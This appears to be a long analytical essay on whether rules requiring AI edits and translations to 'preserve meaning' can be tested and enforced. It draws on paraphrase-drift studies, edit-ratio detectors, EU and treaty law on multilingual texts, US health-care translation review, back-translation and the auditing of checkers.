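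A checker that compared only neighbouring versions could easily miss such changes. A bus that "received a fine" is one word away from a bus that "received compensation". In Geng and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B turned "We begin with a prologue" into "The story commences with a prologue", then alternated between that and "The narrative begins with a prologue". After the first round, neighbouring versions differ only by synonyms, so comparing them doesn't show that "we" has gone. *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025) shows drift building up over three Turkish–English round trips and criticises standard metrics such as xCOMET for scoring each output without regard to its place in the chain.

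Even a comparison with the original can miss large losses of meaning if it is crude. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed an invented news story about library renovations through 100 copies of Gemini 3 Flash. On average, only 8.8 of 26 details (34%) survived, yet the embedding similarity to the original was still about 0.78. Hedges, quotations and percentages mostly disappeared within a few rounds. The instruction to share "the important parts" allowed cuts, and the story shrank from 195 words to about 50. The result is therefore stronger evidence that similarity scores can miss lost details than that paraphrasing loses them.

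The same experiments show that repetition doesn't always make text more confident. Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very cautious to absolutely certain. The cautious ones became bolder and the bold ones more cautious, until nearly all the differences had gone.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, offer some evidence for checking each step. They gave models documents from 52 fields, such as recipes and accounts, and asked them to make an edit and then undo it. For example, a model might split a ledger by type of expense and then merge the parts again. A perfect model would return the original every time. After ten such round trips, GPT-5.4 had preserved 71.5% of the content and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.9%.

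Most of this damage came suddenly. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points caused about 80% of the loss, so a good comparison at each step would have caught most of it. Laban and colleagues could measure the damage because they wrote a separate program for each kind of document. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect. General similarity measures, and GPT-5.4 as a judge, accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in these scores. Smaller errors made up about 5 of the 28.5 points GPT-5.4 lost, and a test of single steps might miss those. The models date from early 2026, except GPT-4o, which is much older and preserved only 14.7%, so current models may well do better than GPT-5.4.

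### New writing under another name

A meaning test can also fail when somebody misnames the operation, because it is hard to prove what the AI did. An author might have a chatbot write an article from a three-line outline, then tell a journal that AI only copy-edited it. A company could label a tool "translate" even though it adds paragraphs. Neither label is decisive, since the European Commission defines standard editing as work that generates no new content, and OpenAI's exception for transformations forbids certain additions whatever the user calls the request.

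An investigator who has both the source and the output can easily find large additions. Suppose the outline has 30 words and the article 600. Under the word-matching method that Liu and colleagues used, even if every word of the outline had a partner in the article, only 5% of the article's words would have a partner in the outline, and F1 would be about 0.10. A real translation would score far higher, although idioms and free phrasing would lower its score somewhat. Word matching works poorly for short additions, such as "750 g of" in a jam recipe, because they hardly change the share of matched words. To find these, the investigator needs to list the claims in the output and check whether the source entails each one.

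Even a perfect match between the two texts doesn't show who wrote the source, or when. A French article may be a faithful translation of an English one that a chatbot wrote a minute earlier. It would pass a meaning test, but a reader who took "translated by AI" to mean that a person wrote the English would be misled. Dated drafts, a document's version history, signed metadata or the provider's record of the conversation could expose this. The students' essays from 2021 are an unusually clear case, because the first drafts are older than ChatGPT. Most honest authors have less evidence. Some write in one sitting and keep no drafts, metadata disappears when they paste the text elsewhere, and providers may have deleted the conversation for privacy reasons.

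The finished text is weak evidence by itself. A watermark suggests that software chose the words, but software also chooses the words in an honest machine translation of a human article. Researchers have found that rewriting can weaken a watermark while seeming to keep the meaning, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

Small edits can also add up to new writing, even when each one is accurately labeled an edit. An author may ask for light polishing eight times, accept each small change, and end up with an essay that makes a different argument in different words, though each step might pass a check. A journal that asks its authors to confirm that the edits reflect their own original work would need to compare the first draft with the last, and the author may be the only person who could have kept the first draft.

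## Can a rule about preserved meaning be made to work?

Whoever writes the rule has to decide what it should protect before choosing a test. If the rule's purpose has little to do with meaning, a meaning test is the wrong one, even if nobody could game it.

### Is meaning the right thing to protect?

Suppose a literary prize excludes work by AI, and one entrant has a chatbot paraphrase her story. A faithful paraphrase passes a two-way entailment test, although the chatbot chose nearly every word. Another entrant writes his own story but accepts one AI suggestion, which changes "she will come back" to "she may come back" in the last line. His story fails the test because the ending has changed, although he wrote almost all of it. The judges care who chose the words, so they need a measure of wording. Newspaper readers mostly want to know whose claims they are reading, and sameness of meaning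 is a better guide to that. This helps to justify the European Commission's exemption for translations.

A safety rule is about what the output newly allows someone to do. Suppose a user pastes in a year of messages between neighbours, with the four digits of a storeroom code scattered through them, and asks for everything about the storeroom in one line. The answer loses almost all of the source's meaning. It meets OpenAI's condition that a transformation add nothing to its source, because every digit was already there, but it lets the user open the storeroom without hours of reading. Reversing the verdict of a film review, by contrast, changes its meaning completely and puts nobody at risk.

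An American discharge sheet might tell patients with chest pain to call 911. A faithful translation for a clinic in Lyon would keep that number, though the French ambulance number is 15. Changing 911 to 15 alters what the sheet says but keeps the advice usable.

Sameness of meaning is still a good stand-in where the content itself matters most, as with a dose limit. Even there, the rule should specify which content must be preserved and for which readers.

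### Ways to write the rule

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List of exempt operations | Providers know in advance what is exempt | A translation that reverses the dose is still a translation |
| Score threshold | Cheap, and works on any pair of texts | One lost word hardly moves the score |
| Checklist of what must not change | Each rejection comes with a reason | Misses whatever isn't on the list |
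| Measure of how much text changed | Bears directly on who chose the words | Nearly blind to small changes that matter |
| Record of every step | Nobody has to judge meaning | Breaks when text moves between tools |
| Human review | A person can take the purpose into account | Slow, costly and only as good as the reviewer |

A list of exempt operations is the easiest design to apply, and the European Commission relies on one in its guidelines. But an operation's name doesn't guarantee that it preserves meaning. Tran describes software with 68 text operations, most of them marked as changes that a real user might make without altering the meaning. An AI judge compared inputs with outputs. It found the meaning unchanged every time for layout, equivalent notations such as date formats, and stray spaces or quotation marks around a text, and in 74% of cases for typos, synonyms and dropped minor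 words. The average across all the operations that were supposed to preserve meaning was 67%.

That average is probably too low, since it includes operations that put a persona or an emotional remark in front of the text, and the judge tended to treat such additions as changing the message. The test also used few texts. Still, the operations that passed every time leave the words almost untouched, and hardly anyone would dispute that they preserve meaning. The disputes are about translation and paraphrase, and for those a list can only stipulate an answer.

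A score threshold has the opposite fault. It depends on the actual texts, but any threshold that accepts the harmless rewording of the drug leaflet also accepts the version without "not". A threshold can still catch large failures, such as an output about a different subject.

A checklist is more promising because it focuses on the few words that pose most of the risk to meaning. A reasonable one would cover numbers, names, negation, modality (words such as "may" and "must"), scope ("some adults" becoming "adults") and cause ("linked to" becoming "causes"). Ordinary software can compare numbers and names if it recognises that 0.2 kg is 200 g. The other items need a language model or a person. In Kaliutau's audit with planted qualifiers, such a list made AI judges much stricter. In an earlier study of 40 topics, Kaliutau had also tried comparing the two texts word by word, but kept the checklist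 because it reduced false approvals the most.

A checklist lets an author object to a specific change that anyone can check, such as "some" becoming "all". It won't catch a lost joke or hint. It will also reject changes that somebody wanted, such as replacing 911 with a local emergency number like 15, so whoever orders the work has to be able to waive an item.

### Measuring how much the AI changed

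Several researchers have tried to grade the extent of AI editing instead of judging its effect. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, use an edit ratio. They count the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, then divide by the length of the longer text. Here is the result for the leaflet:

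| Output | Words to change | Edit ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Negation dropped | 1 | 0.06 |
| Hedge dropped | 3 | 0.17 |
| Reworded | 9 | 0.50 |
| French | 20 | 0.95 |

A rule that exempted edits below 0.2 would exempt both versions that mislead patients and neither of the sound ones. But the same ranking is about right for the literary prize, because the AI chose at most one word in the version without "not" and nearly all the words in the French version.

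Calculating an edit ratio requires the source text. Shan and colleagues asked three models to edit 1,000 human documents at target ratios of 30%, 50% and 70%, but they had to measure the actual ratios afterwards because a request doesn't guarantee the amount of change. A button labelled "light edit" is therefore weak evidence of what the tool did. Without the source, an investigator has to infer the editing from the finished text, and Shan and colleagues found that editing leaves a much less regular trace than AI writing does. Compared with human texts, those written from scratch by AI had a more varied vocabulary and a more even spread of words. Edited texts had a slightly more varied vocabulary but a less even spread, so a detector that looks for the marks of AI writing could miss them.

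Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, trained a model to infer the extent of editing from the finished text alone. For each word, it estimates whether AI edited the word and how large the change was. The overall score is

S = Q × M,

where Q is the share of words that AI edited and M is the average size of those edits, from 0 to 1. Changing 90% of the words by 0.2 each gives 0.18, and so does replacing 18% of the words outright. Those are very different edits, which is why Bao and colleagues report Q and M separately. When users asked for heavier polishing, Q rose steadily and M hardly changed, so the models mostly altered more words and not each word more.

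Given a random edited word and a random unedited word, the model ranked the edited one higher about 88% of the time. Its overall score for a text rose when AI edited the text further, fell when people edited AI writing, and barely changed when people edited human writing.

But it doesn't detect deletions. Bao and colleagues built their training labels by matching each word of the edited text to the source, so a deleted word gets no label. In the leaflet without "not", all 17 remaining words match the source. Its correct score under this scheme is therefore 0, the best possible, and a regulator who used the scheme to find changes of meaning would clear this dangerous leaflet. The harmless rewording scores at least 0.17, because the words that moved to the front count as insertions.

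Embedding similarity is also a poor measure of how heavily a text was edited. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) applies three measures of edit strength to test data from *EditLens*, a collection of human texts and AI-edited versions. Scores on the two measures that compare wording were spread fairly evenly from light to heavy editing, but embedding similarity scores bunched towards the high end, which leaves little room for a threshold between light and heavy edits.

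Detectors can also react to human editing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested them on academic writing before and after professional editing. The more an editor had revised a paper, the more some detectors shifted towards classifying it as AI-written, while others shifted the opposite way. Under a rule that relied on the wrong detector, an author writing in a second language could fail because she had paid a person to correct her English. Results from Bao and colleagues suggest that newer detectors may avoid this, but a disputed case should be decided from the source text if anyone has kept it.

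### Records and reviewers

Recording every step avoids both inference and judgement, and works best inside one organisation, where a single system can log each edit. In *Transparency as Architecture*, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) examine automated fact-checking, where a model drafts an assessment from several sources and journalists revise it, perhaps more than once. They conclude that nobody can separate the human contributions cleanly from the AI ones, that existing metadata formats can't represent a sentence with several origins, and that no common format works across platforms. They analysed two uses of AI and ran no experiment. Their claim that the contributions can't be separated may be too strong for a newsroom that logs every keystroke, but their argument is convincing for text that people copy between programs. Even a complete record doesn't show whether an operation went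 well, so a French leaflet with the dose limit reversed could still be accurately labelled "Translated by AI".

Only human review can take account of why the reader needs the text, but reviewers miss things. The ordinary WMT annotators marked only about a fifth of the errors that skilled translators found. Kaliutau suggests showing the reviewer the original phrase next to the edited sentence, which would help most where a single qualifier has changed. Few organisations can afford to have a person read everything, so the practical choice is often to use a program to select which texts a person sees.

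### What a good test would achieve

Suppose a hospital group produces 10,000 AI-simplified instruction sheets, 2% of which change the meaning of the original. Suppose also that a test catches 90% of the changed sheets and wrongly flags 10% of the sheets that preserve the meaning.

| | Test flags it | Test passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning changed | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Meaning kept | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
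| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flags are right, about 16%. Of the 8,840 sheets that pass, 20 should have been flagged, about 0.2%. Flags are much less reliable than passes because changed sheets are rare. The test wrongly flags only a small fraction of the sound sheets, but there are so many of them that they make up most of the flags.

Whether that is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If a nurse rereads each flagged sheet, she reads 1,160 sheets instead of 10,000 and removes nine-tenths of the errors. If a journal responds to each flag by accusing the author of letting AI change her argument, 84% of the accusations are false, so no journal should use the test that way.

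It also depends on the cost of a missed error. If a review costs €10 and reviewers are always right, reviewing the flagged sheets costs €11,600 and prevents 180 errors, so the test is better than no checking when an error costs more than about €64. Reviewing the rest would cost another €88,400 and prevent the last 20 errors, which is worthwhile when an error costs more than €4,420. Between those two figures, the test is the sensible choice. A slightly exaggerated claim about a vitamin probably costs less than the lower figure, and a wrong dose of a blood thinner could cost far more than the higher one. Real reviewers miss errors, so reading everything is less attractive than these figures suggest.

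The same test gives different results when more of the outputs are faulty.

| Outputs that change meaning | Flags that are right | Passed texts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 79% | 4.5% |

The bottom row is closer to how often small models changed the certainty of paraphrased findings. At that rate, a checker's flags can be trusted but its passes can't, so a regulator can't approve a checker without knowing which system it will check.

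These calculations treat missed errors as random. If the test catches every wrong number but misses every lost hedge, all 20 missed sheets might have the same fault, and most of them might go to patients with one kind of condition.

### Settling sameness by procedure

Lawyers, hospitals and survey researchers have needed texts to mean the same in several languages since long before AI existed. They mostly decide who may declare that the meaning is the same and what happens if that person is wrong, rather than trying to measure sameness.

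Treaties are the purest case of a rule that presumes meaning is preserved, because a treaty can take effect without anyone proving that its French version matches its English one. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the versions that the parties have authenticated are equally authoritative unless they agree otherwise, and readers may presume that a term has the same meaning in each. If a comparison reveals a difference that the ordinary rules of interpretation can't remove, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's purpose.

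Judges have reconciled awkward pairs of texts in this way. In a case about a treaty between the United States and Italy, the English text referred to "interests" in property, which can be broad, and the Italian to "diritti reali", a narrower class of property rights. A chamber of the International Court of Justice chose the narrower sense because the English word could also have that meaning. Martino objects in *Determining Indeterminacy* that the presumption of same meaning provides only a "veneer of certainty". That is fair as a description of language, but the presumption is useful because it gives everyone the same starting point and settles who has to raise a problem.

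EU law, which is written in 24 languages, is similar. In 1982 the European Court of Justice held in *Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita* that the language versions are equally authentic, so interpreting a provision involves comparing them. If this is taken seriously, a Romanian business can't fully trust the Romanian text.

*The duty to compare language versions of EU law* (Van der Jeught, 2026) describes a case that the EU's Court of Justice decided in October 2025. An EU regulation barred state aid to companies in difficulty but treated small firms less than three years old more leniently. The Romanian version had "at least three years" instead of "less than three years", so the exception covered older firms instead, and the error stood for more than six years. During the pandemic, Romania gave about €1,945 each to two companies that were thirteen and eighteen years old. After the Commission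 corrected the text, the authorities demanded the money back.

The Court held that the correction applied from the start, since otherwise two incompatible versions of one law would have been in force together. But it let the companies keep the money, because the Romanian text was clear, so nobody could blame them for not checking the other versions, and the Commission had approved the aid scheme. A small wording error had reversed a rule, much as a lost "not" reverses a dose limit, and the Court decided what the text meant separately from who should bear the loss. AI rules could do the same, requiring a provider to correct a bad translation for everyone without penalizing a reader who relied on it in good faith. Van der Jeught goes further and argues that people and companies should never have a duty to compare versions.

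According to Van der Jeught, corrections account for 40% of the consolidated versions of EU directives and 36% of those of regulations. Professional translators and lawyers work on these texts, usually under great time pressure. A rule for AI that assumed error-free translation would therefore set a standard that EU legislators don't meet.

Sworn translation gives the decision to an individual. In many countries a court or ministry authorises certain translators to sign and stamp a statement that a translation is accurate. Under Germany's code of civil procedure, a translation certified this way counts as correct and complete until somebody proves otherwise. The translator who signs has a reputation and a licence to lose. An AI system has neither, though a company could accept liability for its output.

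### Human review of machine translation in US health care

American health regulators require a qualified human translator to review a machine translation only when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The rule, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* in the Code of Federal Regulations, does not define sameness of meaning or set an error rate.

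The rule was still in the code on 20 July 2026. A federal court had struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but only those on gender identity. In June 2026 HHS, the US health department, said it would continue to enforce the remaining protections, including those against discrimination by national origin, which are the basis for the language duties. In July, HHS stopped treating unequal effects as discrimination under an older civil rights law, so it must now find intent to discriminate under that law. That change concerns separate regulations and leaves the translation rule in place, though it may mean HHS is less interested in enforcing language access.

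Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* reports that HHS, when preparing the requirement, argued that all the studies it had reviewed found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". That argument is weaker now because translation systems have improved a great deal, at least for languages such as Spanish. The case for review now depends more on languages such as Haitian Creole and on the harm that rare errors can do.

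Nguyen (2026), in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, points out that many medical documents will meet at least one of the three conditions. HHS nevertheless declined in 2024 to require review of every machine translation. In an emergency, it allows the hospital to use the translation first and have a translator review it as soon as practicable, and it advises warning patients that the text may contain errors. Some states have added rules. California requires a disclaimer on AI communications to patients if no human has reviewed them, and in May 2026 its senate was considering a bill that would not count unreviewed AI output as a translation.

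This design avoids most of the trouble with the word "semantics" in the AI Act, because the person reviewing a discharge sheet knows that a patient will act on it. Its weak point is deciding which texts to review. A clerk who thinks an appointment letter is routine may not notice that it tells the patient to stop a medicine the night before. The rule also doesn't prescribe how thorough a review must be, and having a translator skim forty fluent pages achieves little.

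### Back-translation and what it misses

Survey researchers often can't read the languages of their questionnaires. A common remedy, which the psychologist Richard Brislin helped to popularise in 1970, has four steps:

1. A bilingual person translates the questionnaire.
2. Another bilingual person, who hasn't seen the original, translates the result back.
3. The researchers compare the two versions in their own language.
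4. They query any differences and have the translation revised.

The method turns a comparison across languages into one within a single language, which the researchers can make themselves. But they never look at the text that respondents will read, so they can accept a bad translation or reject a good one. These French examples are invented.

| Original | French version | Translated back | Comparison suggests | What French readers get |
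|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have you felt blue? | Vous êtes-vous senti bleu ? | Have you felt blue? | Perfect | A puzzling question about a colour |
| Are you sleeping well? | Tu dors bien ? | Are you sleeping well? | Perfect | Something too familiar for an elderly stranger |
| Take no more than four tablets. | Prenez pas plus que quatre comprimé. | Take no more than four tablets. | Perfect | Faulty French that the back-translator tidied up |
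| Patients should not take more than four tablets. | Les patients ne doivent pas prendre plus de quatre comprimés. | Patients must not take more than four tablets. | A fault | Normal wording for a leaflet |

A very literal translation does well on back-translation because it is easy to reverse. A skilled back-translator makes the check less reliable by guessing what the original must have been. Language models are extremely good at such guesses, and a model that translates in both directions may misread the same phrase twice and return the original intact. The software Tran describes includes round-trip translation among its ways of rewording a text without changing its meaning, which assumes what back-translation is supposed to check.

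Back-translation is still a cheap way to find checklist errors such as omissions, wrong numbers and reversed negations. Someone has to read the translation itself to judge its tone and naturalness. Instead of back-translation, the European Social Survey has translators work independently, meet with a reviewer to settle differences, try the questions on respondents, and document the decisions. This takes more people, who must be available in each language.

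### How to audit a checker

Most of these designs involve a checker, either a program or a person, and somebody has to find out how often it is wrong. Auditing a sample of approved texts is slow. If 0.2% are faulty, as in the hospital example, an auditor who reads 1,000 will find about two errors. Planting errors is much quicker because the auditor knows each one is there.

A checker that rejects everything would score perfectly on a test made up only of planted errors. Kaliutau used near-copies as controls, but these catch only a checker that rejects even near-copies. One that rejects all heavy rewording could still score well, because his rewrites were much further from their sources. Leaving out the planted sentence, the typical rewrite had a word overlap with its source of 0.19, where 1 means identical. Kaliutau himself recommends adding valid full paraphrases.

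A better set varies the amount of change and the meaning separately. For the leaflet, it could contain these four versions:

| | Meaning kept | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit | "Reduce" becomes "ease" | "Not" disappears |
| Full rewrite | The reworded leaflet | The reworded leaflet, with "take no more than" changed to "take more than" |

A checker that tracks the amount of change will approve both small edits and reject both rewrites, so it will be right half the time. One that tracks meaning will approve the left-hand column and reject the right. The auditor needs several people to agree that the left-hand versions are sound, and should discard any they disagree on or put them in a separate group. Tran's evaluation has two other safeguards that would suit an audit. It reports how far each version moved from its source, to show that the judge wasn't approving near-copies. It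 also includes operations meant to alter the content, and the judge called the meaning unchanged in only 15% of those.

Testing a checker takes a larger sample than most people expect. In Kaliutau's audit, one judge with the checklist approved none of 78 altered rewrites, a perfect score. But a judge that missed almost 4% of such changes would still have a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same. Similarly, if a checker wrongly rejects 10 of 100 sound paraphrases, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

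Error rates also have to be measured separately for each language and each kind of change. Suppose 95% of a hospital's sheets are in Spanish, where the checker catches 92% of errors, and 5% are in Haitian Creole, where it catches 52%. The checker's overall rate is 90%, the same as in the example above, yet nearly half of the errors in Haitian Creole get through. Testing six kinds of change in 24 languages with 100 planted errors each would take 14,400 errors, plus the sound paraphrases. An auditor with less money should start with reversed instructions and lost qualifiers in the languages that the translation system handles worst.

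The developer shouldn't see the test set in advance, or the checker may get better at catching the planted errors but not others. The auditor should repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model or the prompt, since rewording the prompt alone can alter an AI judge's verdicts. Planted errors show how often a checker misses a fault, but not how often faults occur. To estimate that, the auditor needs a person to read a random sample of real outputs that haven't been through the checker. In the hospital example, 1,000 unchecked sheets would contain about 20 changes of meaning, enough for a rough estimate of the 2% rate.
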